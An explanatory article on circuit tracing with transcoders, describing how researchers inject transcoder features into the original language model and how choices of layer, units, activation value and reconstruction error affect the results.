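# Injecting transcoder features into the original model: layers, reconstruction error and activation values

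## What is a transcoder feature, and why is it put back into the original model?

Circuit tracing is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by describing their internal workings. It replaces part of a language model with a transcoder, a substitute that people can read more easily, and draws a graph of how the substitute arrives at a particular word. Because the graph describes the substitute, researchers check it against the original model. They change the strength of one of the transcoder's units, called a feature, write the change into the original model, and see whether the model responds as the graph predicts. This is called injecting a transcoder feature. It can be done in several ways, which can give different results.

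### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. At each token position the model carries a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token (the embedding), and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

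$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream from the layer below. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and copies in transformed information, mostly from the positions with large weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

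Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Injection also adds a vector to the stream, and later layers process the sum in the same way whether that vector came from a layer or a researcher.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies an 18-layer research model at Anthropic that completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The name and the request for a sport are at different positions in the prompt, so attention has to bring them together, and presumably one or more MLP layers connect Jordan with basketball. We want to know which layers do this, and through what steps.

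Individual neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions, so that features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and point out that neurons with mixed meanings can arise without it. If the superposition hypothesis is right, concepts correspond to directions in the vector space that involve many neurons, and researchers have to find those directions.

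### Transcoders

A transcoder finds them by imitating an MLP layer with a much wider network in which few units are active at once. The idea had been around under other names when Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked it out and showed how to trace circuits with it. Their transcoder takes the vector $x$ that the MLP layer reads and computes

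$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ is one feature's encoder vector. Its dot product with $x$ measures how far the residual stream points in that direction. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the result is the feature's activation. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature writes. The transcoder's output is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training pushes this output towards the true MLP output while penalising activations, so nearly all features have zero activation on any given token.

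Transcoder features are often easy to interpret. One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gets its largest inputs from tokens like "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which are endings of mostly Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also rated 50 random transcoder features from a 410-million-parameter model, mixed with 50 features from an older tool, without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others.

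The older tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has nearly the same architecture but a different target: it takes in a vector of activations and rebuilds that same vector. An SAE therefore gives an inventory of a state. A transcoder starts from what the layer reads and has to produce what the layer writes, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. This makes circuits much easier to trace. If one feature sits in an early layer and another in a later one, at the same token position, the first contributes to the second

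$$z_i \, \big( f_{dec}^{\,i} \cdot f_{enc}^{\,i'} \big)$$

that is, its activation times the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. Only the activation depends on the prompt. With SAE features on either side of an MLP, one would have to go through the MLP's own nonlinear neurons, whose response changes from prompt to prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the harder target also yields more accurate features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods in a testbed where the true features are known. The vectors that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the SAE (1 would be a perfect match). Transcoders did clearly better, but 0.709 is still well short of a perfect match, in a setting much cleaner than a real language model.

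### Features that write to many layers

Dunefsky and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the output of the layer they imitate. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

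Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read there, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the CLT's prediction of the true MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The prediction for layer $\ell$ sums contributions from features at layer $\ell$ and every earlier layer, with a separate decoder for each pair of layers. In a ten-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with $\ell' = \ell$.

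CLTs have extra decoders because several layers in a row often strengthen the same information. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features of the first layer. CLTs are large because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Both CLTs and per-layer transcoders are in use. In a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally do better on GPT-2 even with the same number of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders are not dramatically worse.

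Neither kind reproduces the MLP layers exactly. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in 2024, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, reports that CLTs account for roughly 70 to 80% of the variance in two smaller open models.

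### From substitute to graph

If the CLT's predictions replace all the MLP layers, the errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out very easy test prompts and found that this replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the rest. That is impressive for a substitute but not accurate enough to explain a particular answer.

The local replacement model applies to a single prompt. It starts from the CLT and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The denominators rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. At every layer and position, the model also adds back the reconstruction error from that run, the true MLP output minus the CLT's prediction, as a constant. Its activations and logits then match the original model's exactly, because these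 constants make up any remaining difference.

The only nonlinearity that remains is the threshold of each feature, so the influence of one feature on another is a matter of multiplying and adding. An attribution graph lays out these influences. Its nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ (layer $\ell_s$, position $c_s$) to a target feature $t$ (layer $\ell_t$, position $c_t$) has the weight

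$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} \, J_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t} \, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

This expression extends the one from Dunefsky and colleagues by summing over all the layers that the source writes to before the target reads, and by including the frozen Jacobian $J$. $J$ is the linear map that carries a vector from one place in the residual stream to another, along residual connections and through attention heads, while attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs stay fixed. When source and target share a position and no attention head is involved, $J$ leaves the vector unchanged.

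For example, suppose a feature at layer 3 has activation 5, and its decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with the encoder vector of a feature at layer 6. The edge between the two features is then 5 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2. If the layer 6 feature's other incoming edges add up to 1, its total input is 3, so it is active if its threshold is 1.5. Without the layer 3 feature, its input would be 1, and it would be inactive.

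Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so an algorithm prunes the nodes with little influence on the output. Researchers then manually group features that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes. In the Michael Jordan graph, one supernode contains features for the name "Michael", an early feature for the token pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and a few that respond to Jordan along with unrelated things. The simplified graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote saying a sport, and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from the Michael Jordan supernode through features for discussions of basketball, and raises the logit of "basketball" while lowering that of "football".

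### Why the graph needs a test

This account may be wrong about the original model, since exact agreement on one prompt shows little about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example of how this happens. The original model is a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, with two neurons per input. A transcoder trained on it normally recovers this solution. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this whole input and outputs the whole answer, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The original model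 has no such feature. Both give the right answer on the repeated input, but if only its first number changes, the transcoder's memorising feature affects all three outputs, while only one output changes in the original. Olah presents this as a preliminary note on a toy problem. It shows that a good fit can't rule out such features, but not how common they are in real transcoders.

CLTs can also misrepresent the steps a model takes to compute its answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network with a known multi-step circuit, which the CLT can rewrite as a sum of one-step shortcuts. If A leads to B and B leads to C in the original network, the CLT's graph can show A leading directly to both B and C. The paper attributes this partly to commonly used sparsity penalties. Its evidence that the same thing happens in real language models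 is still preliminary.

The fit of the substitute can't show whether the original model computes in the same way, and neither can an experiment on the substitute. Turning down the Michael Jordan features in the local replacement model reduces their direct effect on the basketball features by the amount on the edges, because the edges describe that model's own computation. The experiment therefore has to be done in the original model. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that, in interpretability generally, claiming a feature helps explain a network's computation requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) requires the substitute to respond to a perturbation as the original does.

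To inject a feature, a researcher calculates how its contribution would change at a new activation value and adds the difference to the original model. This is possible because a transcoder's decoder vectors have the same length as the residual stream. The graph predicts which later features should rise or fall after this intervention, and how the logits should change. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It fixes its supernodes before measuring any effects, so that features can't be regrouped to fit the results, and gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

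On the Michael Jordan prompt, the results agreed with the graph. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode, as expected for two parallel paths. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect on the logit.

To get such a result, however, the experimenter has to make three choices that the graph doesn't determine. The first is the range of layers to intervene on. The features in a supernode read at different layers and each writes to many, while an edge combines all those contributions into a single number. The second is whether to leave the reconstruction error in place or discard it together with the original MLP output. The third is the new activation value. Suppressing a feature can mean setting it to zero or to a negative number, which no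 feature takes when the transcoder runs normally.

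## What exactly is added to the model when one feature is changed at one layer?

In the simplest case, a per-layer transcoder, changing one feature adds the change in the feature's activation times its decoder vector to the original model.

### The arithmetic

The experimenter first runs the prompt through the original model and records the vector $x$ that the MLP reads at the chosen layer and token position. The transcoder's encoder turns $x$ into activations, one of which, $a$, belongs to the feature under test. The experimenter picks a target value $a^*$ and runs the same prompt again. When the second run reaches the chosen MLP layer, a hook (a piece of code that runs at a named point in the model's computation and can read or alter the vector there) changes the layer's output $y$ to

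$$y^* = y + (a^* - a)\,d$$

where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. The layer adds $y^*$ to the residual stream instead of $y$, and the later layers compute from there. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns at their values from the first run, because the graph rests on those patterns too. The write can then change what attention heads copy from one position to another, but not the weights they use.

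The rest of the transcoder drops out of the formula. Before the change, the transcoder's prediction is

$$a\,d + \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{dec}$$

where the sum runs over all the other features. Afterwards $a^*$ stands in place of $a$, and every other term is the same as before, since the MLP has already read $x$ when the write happens. Subtracting one prediction from the other leaves $(a^* - a)\,d$. Some transcoders have a further term. The per-layer set for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, includes a matrix that multiplies $x$ directly, according to candle-mi's *Validation Scripts and Reference Data*, part of the documentation of an open-source interpretability library. That term cancels as well, and so does the reconstruction error if the experimenter leaves it in place. The second run therefore needs only one number and one vector from the transcoder.

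Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the true MLP output is $(2, 1, 0)$. The feature has activation 3 and decoder vector $(0.5, 0, 0)$, so it contributes $(1.5, 0, 0)$. Setting the activation to −3 changes it by −6, so the hook adds $-6 \times (0.5, 0, 0) = (-3, 0, 0)$ and the output becomes $(-1, 1, 0)$.

To see the cancellation, suppose the transcoder has a second active feature, with activation 2 and decoder vector $(0.2, 0.4, 0)$, and a bias of $(0, 0.1, 0)$. It predicts $(1.9, 0.9, 0)$ before the change and $(-1.1, 0.9, 0)$ after it. The difference is again $(-3, 0, 0)$, and both predictions differ from the corresponding output by the same error, $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$.

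If a feature in the next layer has encoder vector $(0.4, 1, 0)$, its overlap with the decoder vector is 0.2, and the edge between the two features in the attribution graph has weight $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. The write changes the later feature's input by $-6 \times 0.2 = -1.2$, which is minus twice the edge weight. In a real model this relationship is only approximate unless the experimenter also freezes normalisation, because each layer rescales the stream before reading it and the write slightly changes the scale.

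Running the encoder again to check the change can be confusing, because the feature's activation is still 3. The encoder reads the stream before the MLP output is added, so the change doesn't affect its input. The value −3 appears only in the experimenter's calculation, and the only thing added to the original model is the vector $(-3, 0, 0)$.

### Where the vector enters

A decoder vector is part of a predicted MLP output, so it has to be added to the residual stream where the MLP output is added. If the experimenter had added it to the layer's input instead, the MLP's neurons would have processed it and produced a further response. This would also have changed the transcoder's input at that layer, and possibly the activation of the feature being tested.

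candle-mi's *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* lists the places in a layer where a hook can act. Around the MLP these are the stream between attention and the MLP, the normalised input that the MLP reads, the raw MLP output, the output after any further normalisation, and the stream at the end of the layer. For most models the last three are interchangeable as places to write, since the layer only adds its output to the stream and the order of additions doesn't matter. candle-mi itself injects features by adding to the residual stream.

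Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, is an exception, and an important one because much of the open work on transcoders uses it. Its layers normalise the MLP output once more before adding it to the stream. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for this kind of normalisation, written there for the attention half of the layer:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(m) = \frac{1+\gamma}{\text{RMS}(m)}\,m, \qquad \text{RMS}(m) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j m_j^2}$$

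Here $m$ is the raw output, $n$ its number of dimensions and $\gamma$ a learned adjustment. If the raw output is $(2, 1, 0)$ and $\gamma$ is zero, the layer normally adds about $(1.55, 0.77, 0)$ to the stream. If the experimenter adds $(-3, 0, 0)$ before the normalisation, the raw output becomes $(-1, 1, 0)$ and the layer adds about $(-1.22, 1.22, 0)$. The second coordinate rises by 0.45, although the decoder vector is zero there, because normalisation rescales the whole vector. Normalisation also limits the effect of large changes. Adding $(-30, 0, 0)$ instead would yield about $(-1.73, 0.06, 0)$, so a change ten times as large would move the first coordinate only from $-1.22$ to $-1.73$.

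Whether to add the change before or after the normalisation depends on which vector the transcoder learned to predict. Lieberum et al. (2024) released the most widely used transcoders for Gemma 2 as part of *Gemma Scope*. They trained their MLP autoencoders on outputs taken after the extra normalisation, and trained the transcoders the same way except for two changes to the encoder, which don't affect the target. The change should therefore almost certainly be added after the normalisation.

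The encoder must also read the right vector, since a wrong $a$ makes the difference $a^* - a$ wrong. Gemma Scope transcoders read the vector just after the normalisation that precedes the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues moved that normalisation's learned adjustments into the MLP's input weights, and they published code for loading the model with this modification. Anyone who loads the model without it feeds the encoder a vector whose dimensions have the wrong relative sizes. The cross-layer transcoders that candle-mi supports instead read the stream between attention and the MLP. There is no universal convention, so *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open library for finding and testing these circuits, requires every set of transcoders to come with a configuration file that specifies where it reads and writes.

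### Units

Researchers often train transcoders on rescaled vectors. Lieberum and colleagues divided both the inputs and the targets of their transcoders by the square root of the residual stream's dimension, which is 48 for the 2,304-dimensional stream of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. If an experimenter multiplied a feature's activation by its decoder vector in these training units and added the product to the model without undoing the scaling, the added vector would be 48 times too small. The experiment would probably show no effect, and the experimenter could easily conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

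Lieberum and colleagues undid the rescaling before releasing their autoencoders. They multiplied the biases and thresholds by the divisor $C$ and left the weight matrices unchanged. Every activation is then $C$ times larger, and the decoder vectors produce outputs in the model's own units. The same step works for a transcoder.

Even in the right units, an activation doesn't determine the size of an intervention by itself. Doubling a feature's decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues keep every decoder vector at length 1 during training, so a feature with activation 5 writes a vector of length 5. Ameisen and colleagues instead penalise the product of a feature's activation and the length of its decoder vectors, which leaves the length free to vary. Setting a feature to 5 can therefore be a large intervention with one transcoder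 and a small one with another. A steering factor avoids this problem because it multiplies the feature's own activation, but it has no effect on a feature that is inactive on the prompt.

Setting a feature to the activation it already has is a poor test of the set-up. The hook then adds zero, so the model's output doesn't change even if the hook writes at the wrong place or in the wrong units. It is better to compare the transcoder's full prediction with the vector at the point where the write will go. If the scale is wrong, or the write is on the wrong side of a normalisation, the two will usually differ greatly.

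Some disagreement will remain even in a correct set-up. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced Gemma 2's MLP layers with their transcoders, the model's predictions worsened more than with MLP autoencoders of equal sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest explanations including differences between the two models' MLP designs, differences in training, and a mistake in one of the implementations.

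### Why the decoder vector and not the encoder vector

A transcoder feature has two directions, an encoder vector that reads the MLP's input and a decoder vector that writes to its output. People used to sparse autoencoders may treat the two as nearly the same, because an autoencoder reads and rebuilds the same vector and so both directions lie in one space. Lieberum and colleagues start autoencoder training with the encoder as a copy of the decoder, but they don't do this for transcoders because an MLP's input and output are different spaces. In GPT-2 small, the encoder vector of the Polish-surname feature picks out tokens such as "kowski". Its decoder vector is what the first MLP layer adds to the residual stream for such a token, so there is no reason for the two vectors to point the same way.

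To test an edge of the graph, the experimenter adds the source feature's decoder vector to the model's activations, then takes the dot product of the activations at the later layer with the target feature's encoder vector.

Adding a feature's encoder vector to the stream is a valid experiment that tests something different from injecting its decoder vector. Adding the encoder vector before an MLP layer activates the feature in the transcoder, but the original model's MLP may respond with an output that doesn't resemble the decoder vector. Injecting the decoder vector assumes that the MLP makes the feature's contribution and tests what the later layers do with it. Ameisen and colleagues tried encoder vectors, random directions and changes to an earlier feature when they compared how the original model and the local replacement model respond to perturbations. They consider the changes to an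 earlier feature closest to what the model normally encounters, since encoder vectors are the directions the replacement model is most sensitive to and random directions may fall where the model has little activity.

### Setting a value and adding a vector

The formula $y + (a^* - a)\,d$ sets a feature to the value $a^*$. Another common operation, $y + s\,d$, adds a fixed multiple of the decoder vector regardless of the feature's current activation. Both are called steering, and researchers don't always specify which one they used.

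The circuit-tracer library, by Hanna and colleagues, sets a feature's activation to a new value. The user supplies the layer, token position, feature number and value, so their example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0), sets feature 3829 at layer 8 and position 3 to 5. candle-mi instead multiplies the decoder vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the stream, whatever the feature's current activation. The entries below give the multiple of $d$ that each operation adds for three possible activations.

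| Current activation | Set to 5 | Add 5 | Multiply by −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +5 | −6 |
| 8 | −3 | +5 | −16 |

When a feature is inactive, setting its activation to a value and adding that value give the same result, so the distinction hardly matters for an experiment that introduces a feature absent from the prompt. It matters a great deal for suppression, because subtracting 3 turns off a feature whose activation is 3 but leaves one at 8 with an activation of 5 and pushes an inactive one to −3, a value it could never reach by itself. Setting can also weaken a feature that the experimenter meant to strengthen, for example by setting it to 5 where its activation was already 8.

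candle-mi also provides a "Replace" operation, which swaps the whole vector at a hook for another one. It gives the same result as setting if the replacement is $y^*$. If the replacement is the transcoder's own modified prediction, the reconstruction error disappears along with the original output.

### Which tokens

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at one token position, so testing the graph means changing the feature at that position only. Attention heads in later layers can then carry the effect of the change to later positions.

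In candle-mi, adding a decoder vector on its own with the "Add" operation changes every position in the prompt, which may not be intended. The model's activations form a grid of positions by dimensions, and "Add" broadcasts the vector, repeating it at each position. Changing only one position requires an array that holds the decoder vector there and zeros everywhere else.

Researchers sometimes do change features at every token position, usually to see how they affect a longer piece of text. Hanna and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". Normally the model continued in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". They then set a group of features for Spanish to −2 times their original values at every position except the beginning-of-text marker, and kept doing so as the model produced new tokens. It continued with "basket for the Boston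 Celtics". They show only one continuation for each condition, so the example establishes that the language can change but not how often it does.

Leaving out the opening marker makes sense for these transcoders because Lieberum and colleagues excluded such markers from the training data, so the transcoders' activations on that marker are extrapolations.

The first run covers only the prompt, so it supplies no $a$ for generated tokens. To set a feature on those tokens, the software has to run the encoder and compute a new difference at every step. Adding a fixed vector skips this computation, but the feature's resulting level then varies from token to token. Neither method's effect on generated tokens can be compared with a prediction from the graph, since the graph explains only the single token that follows the prompt.

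## Is the transcoder's reconstruction error kept?

Experimenters usually keep the reconstruction error, which is the part of the MLP output that the transcoder fails to predict. They start from the true MLP output and add only the change in a feature's contribution, which leaves the error unchanged. Some experiments instead replace the whole MLP output with the transcoder's edited prediction, which removes the error. The local replacement model adds back an error recorded in an earlier run. These procedures can give different outputs for the same change to the same feature.

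### One edit, three procedures

Suppose the true MLP output is (2, 1, 0) and the transcoder predicts (1.5, 0.8, 0.2), so the error is (0.5, 0.2, −0.2). One feature has activation 3 and decoder vector (0.5, 0, 0), so it contributes (1.5, 0, 0) to the prediction. The other features and the bias contribute the rest. Setting the feature's activation to zero changes its contribution by (−1.5, 0, 0).

*Keeping the error* means adding this change to the true output, which gives (0.5, 1, 0). Hanna and Ameisen (2026) do this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave open Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and setting them to five times their usual activation made it more likely on prompts where the model had failed.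 They kept the error in both experiments, so its removal can't explain either result. The same procedure works for sparse autoencoders, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses it for every intervention.

*Dropping the error* means using the edited prediction as the MLP output, which gives (0, 0.8, 0.2). This differs from the original output by (−2, −0.2, 0.2), of which only (−1.5, 0, 0) comes from editing the feature. The rest comes from leaving out the error, and it would be there even without the edit, because switching to the transcoder's prediction already moves the output from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 0.8, 0.2).

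*Storing the error* means running the transcoder and adding the error recorded on the unmodified prompt. This gives (0, 0.8, 0.2) + (0.5, 0.2, −0.2) = (0.5, 1, 0), the same result as keeping the error. The results differ only when something earlier in the model changes the MLP's input. Suppose an injection at an earlier layer changes that input so that the true output becomes (1, 1, 0.4) and the transcoder's prediction becomes (0.9, 0.7, 0.3). The last column below gives the resulting outputs with no edit at this layer.

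| Error | No change | Feature set to zero | Input changed by an earlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.4) |
| Dropped | (1.5, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Stored | (2, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) | (1.4, 0.9, 0.1) |

Written descriptions don't always make clear whether the experimenters kept the error. Ameisen and colleagues describe injecting a feature's modified decoding in place of the original reconstruction. The true output is the reconstruction plus the error, so this replacement should leave the error unchanged. But a reader could still implement the description by overwriting the whole output, which would drop the error.

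### What dropping the error does to an experiment

In *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in the text-to-image model FLUX.1, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) drop the error when they intervene. To change a feature, they replace the output of that feature's MLP with the transcoder's output and run the rest of the model as normal. They then compare the image with one from the unmodified model, so in principle the two could differ because of the feature or because of the missing error.

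One of their controls suggests that leaving out the error did little harm. They suppressed a feature for reflections in water and mirrors, and in separate control runs they suppressed, at the same strength, two features of the same layer that the graph ranked as unimportant. The annotators noticed no change in any of the 85 control images, even though those runs also used a transcoder in place of an MLP and left out its error. This is good evidence for one layer of an image model, but it may not carry over to language models, whose logits would show much smaller changes than a person would notice in a picture.

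A better baseline is the model with the transcoder in place and no feature changed. In the example, this compares (1.5, 0.8, 0.2) with (0, 0.8, 0.2), which differ by exactly the feature's contribution. But this baseline is a hybrid, and later layers may respond to the edit differently than they would in the original model. *STR* (2026), a method for steering models with fewer side effects, replaces one MLP with a transcoder and trains the replacement to match the original on inputs without steering, to bring the hybrid closer to the original. This is sensible for controlling a model. Testing a circuit would also require drawing the graph with the retrained transcoder, since a graph made with a different transcoder contains different features.

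Dropping the error at every layer, as the replacement model does, is much more damaging. The replacement model matches the original model's next token on 50% of prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. On the other half of these prompts, it gives a different answer before anyone changes a feature, so an injection into it can't show much about why the original model answered as it did. Errors accumulate across layers, and each layer's features read a residual stream unlike those the CLT was trained on.

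It also matters which part of the model the error comes from. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They wrote each activation as a reconstruction plus an error, and the errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. A year before Ameisen and colleagues did so, they made each error a node in the circuit alongside the features, so the circuit could include what the autoencoders had missed.

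They then tested how well circuits explained the model's choice between singular and plural verbs by setting every node outside a circuit to its average value. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage. This is probably because the residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, while an MLP error is only part of what one layer adds. Transcoder errors are of the less damaging kind, but they can still do a lot of damage when they accumulate, as the 50% figure shows.

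### Why a stored error goes stale

Let $x$ be the MLP's input on the unmodified prompt and $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$ the transcoder's error there. Adding $e(x)$ to the transcoder's output gives the true output exactly, by definition. If an earlier injection changes the input to $x'$, the stored error is still $e(x)$, and the result differs from the true output by

$$\text{MLP}(x') - \big[\text{TC}(x') + e(x)\big] = e(x') - e(x)$$

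This is zero only if the transcoder makes the same error on both inputs. Hanna and Ameisen therefore describe the local replacement model as identical to the original model only on the given input.

In the last column of the table, the new error is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), but the procedure adds the old one, (0.5, 0.2, −0.2). The result, (1.4, 0.9, 0.1), is about 0.51 away from the true output, whereas the transcoder's prediction without any correction is 0.33 away. The numbers are made up, but they show that adding the old error can be worse than adding no error. For a small change in the input, adding the old error should be better, because the new error will be close to it. The exception is a change that pushes a feature across its threshold, where JumpReLU makes the activation jump.

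Once the input has changed, the stored error is out of date, because it is the part of the MLP's response to the original input that the transcoder missed. The original model recomputes this part on every run, while the stored vector stays fixed. For the same reason, error nodes in an attribution graph have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Suppose the Michael Jordan features strengthen a basketball feature partly through MLP computation that the transcoder missed. The graph assigns that part to an error node with no link to the Michael Jordan features, so it underestimates the effect of suppressing them in the original model.

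Injecting at one layer and keeping the error avoids this problem, since all the later layers contain the original MLPs and there is nothing to store. The problem returns when an experimenter holds the MLP outputs of several layers at precomputed values, because those values include the errors from the unmodified prompt. Mazur and colleagues use stored errors in their graphs, but their interventions drop the error of the MLP they edit, so their predictions and tests treat that layer differently.

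### How much the error accounts for

The normalised reconstruction error is 11.5% for the 18-layer model's CLT and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. If these are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the error vector is about a third as long as the typical variation in MLP output in the smaller model and almost half as long in Haiku. The rest is split among about 88 features per token in the smaller model and 235 in Haiku, so a single feature's contribution may well be smaller than the error. Dropping the error could then change the output more than the edit does.

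Ameisen and colleagues measure the error's share of an attribution graph with a replacement score, the fraction of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. It averaged 0.61 for the largest CLT of the 18-layer model, so about 39% of the influence in its graphs came from error nodes. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features averaged 0.37. Their completeness score, which measures how much of each important node's direct input comes from nodes other than errors, was similar for both, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders. Shi and colleagues suggest that CLTs do better on the replacement score because their paths are shorter and so less likely to pass through an error node.

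Shi and colleagues also warn against treating unexplained variance and the share of paths through errors as estimates of the same thing. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, compares four transcoder designs. The one with the worst reconstruction came second on the replacement score because it had more active features, 452 per token, for influence to pass through. The paper's own design scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness with 360 active features.

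Graphs built on all of the original MLP neurons have no reconstruction error because they leave nothing out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives them a replacement score of 1.0. However, many neurons are active at once, and they are often hard to interpret.

Averages also hide prompts on which the error is very large. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request to write malware that searches for passwords, with the letters scrambled and oddly capitalised, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens in the attribution graph were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features at the start of the answer came from. They attribute this to the prompt being unlike typical text, which the CLT reconstructs better. An experimenter could still inject the refusal features and test their effects later in the model. But the scrambled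 tokens have almost no features to inject, and dropping the errors there would discard most of what the MLPs computed about the request.

### What the error contains

The errors of sparse autoencoders can be partly predicted from the activations that the autoencoders read, according to experiments by Engels and colleagues that Shi and colleagues summarise. Linear predictions of the error vector had an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the autoencoder (1 would be a perfect prediction). Predicting only the squared length of the error worked better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Tokens that were hard for small autoencoders mostly stayed hard for larger ones. Leaving out either the predictable part of the error or the remainder made the model's next-token predictions worse, in proportion to the length of the part left out.

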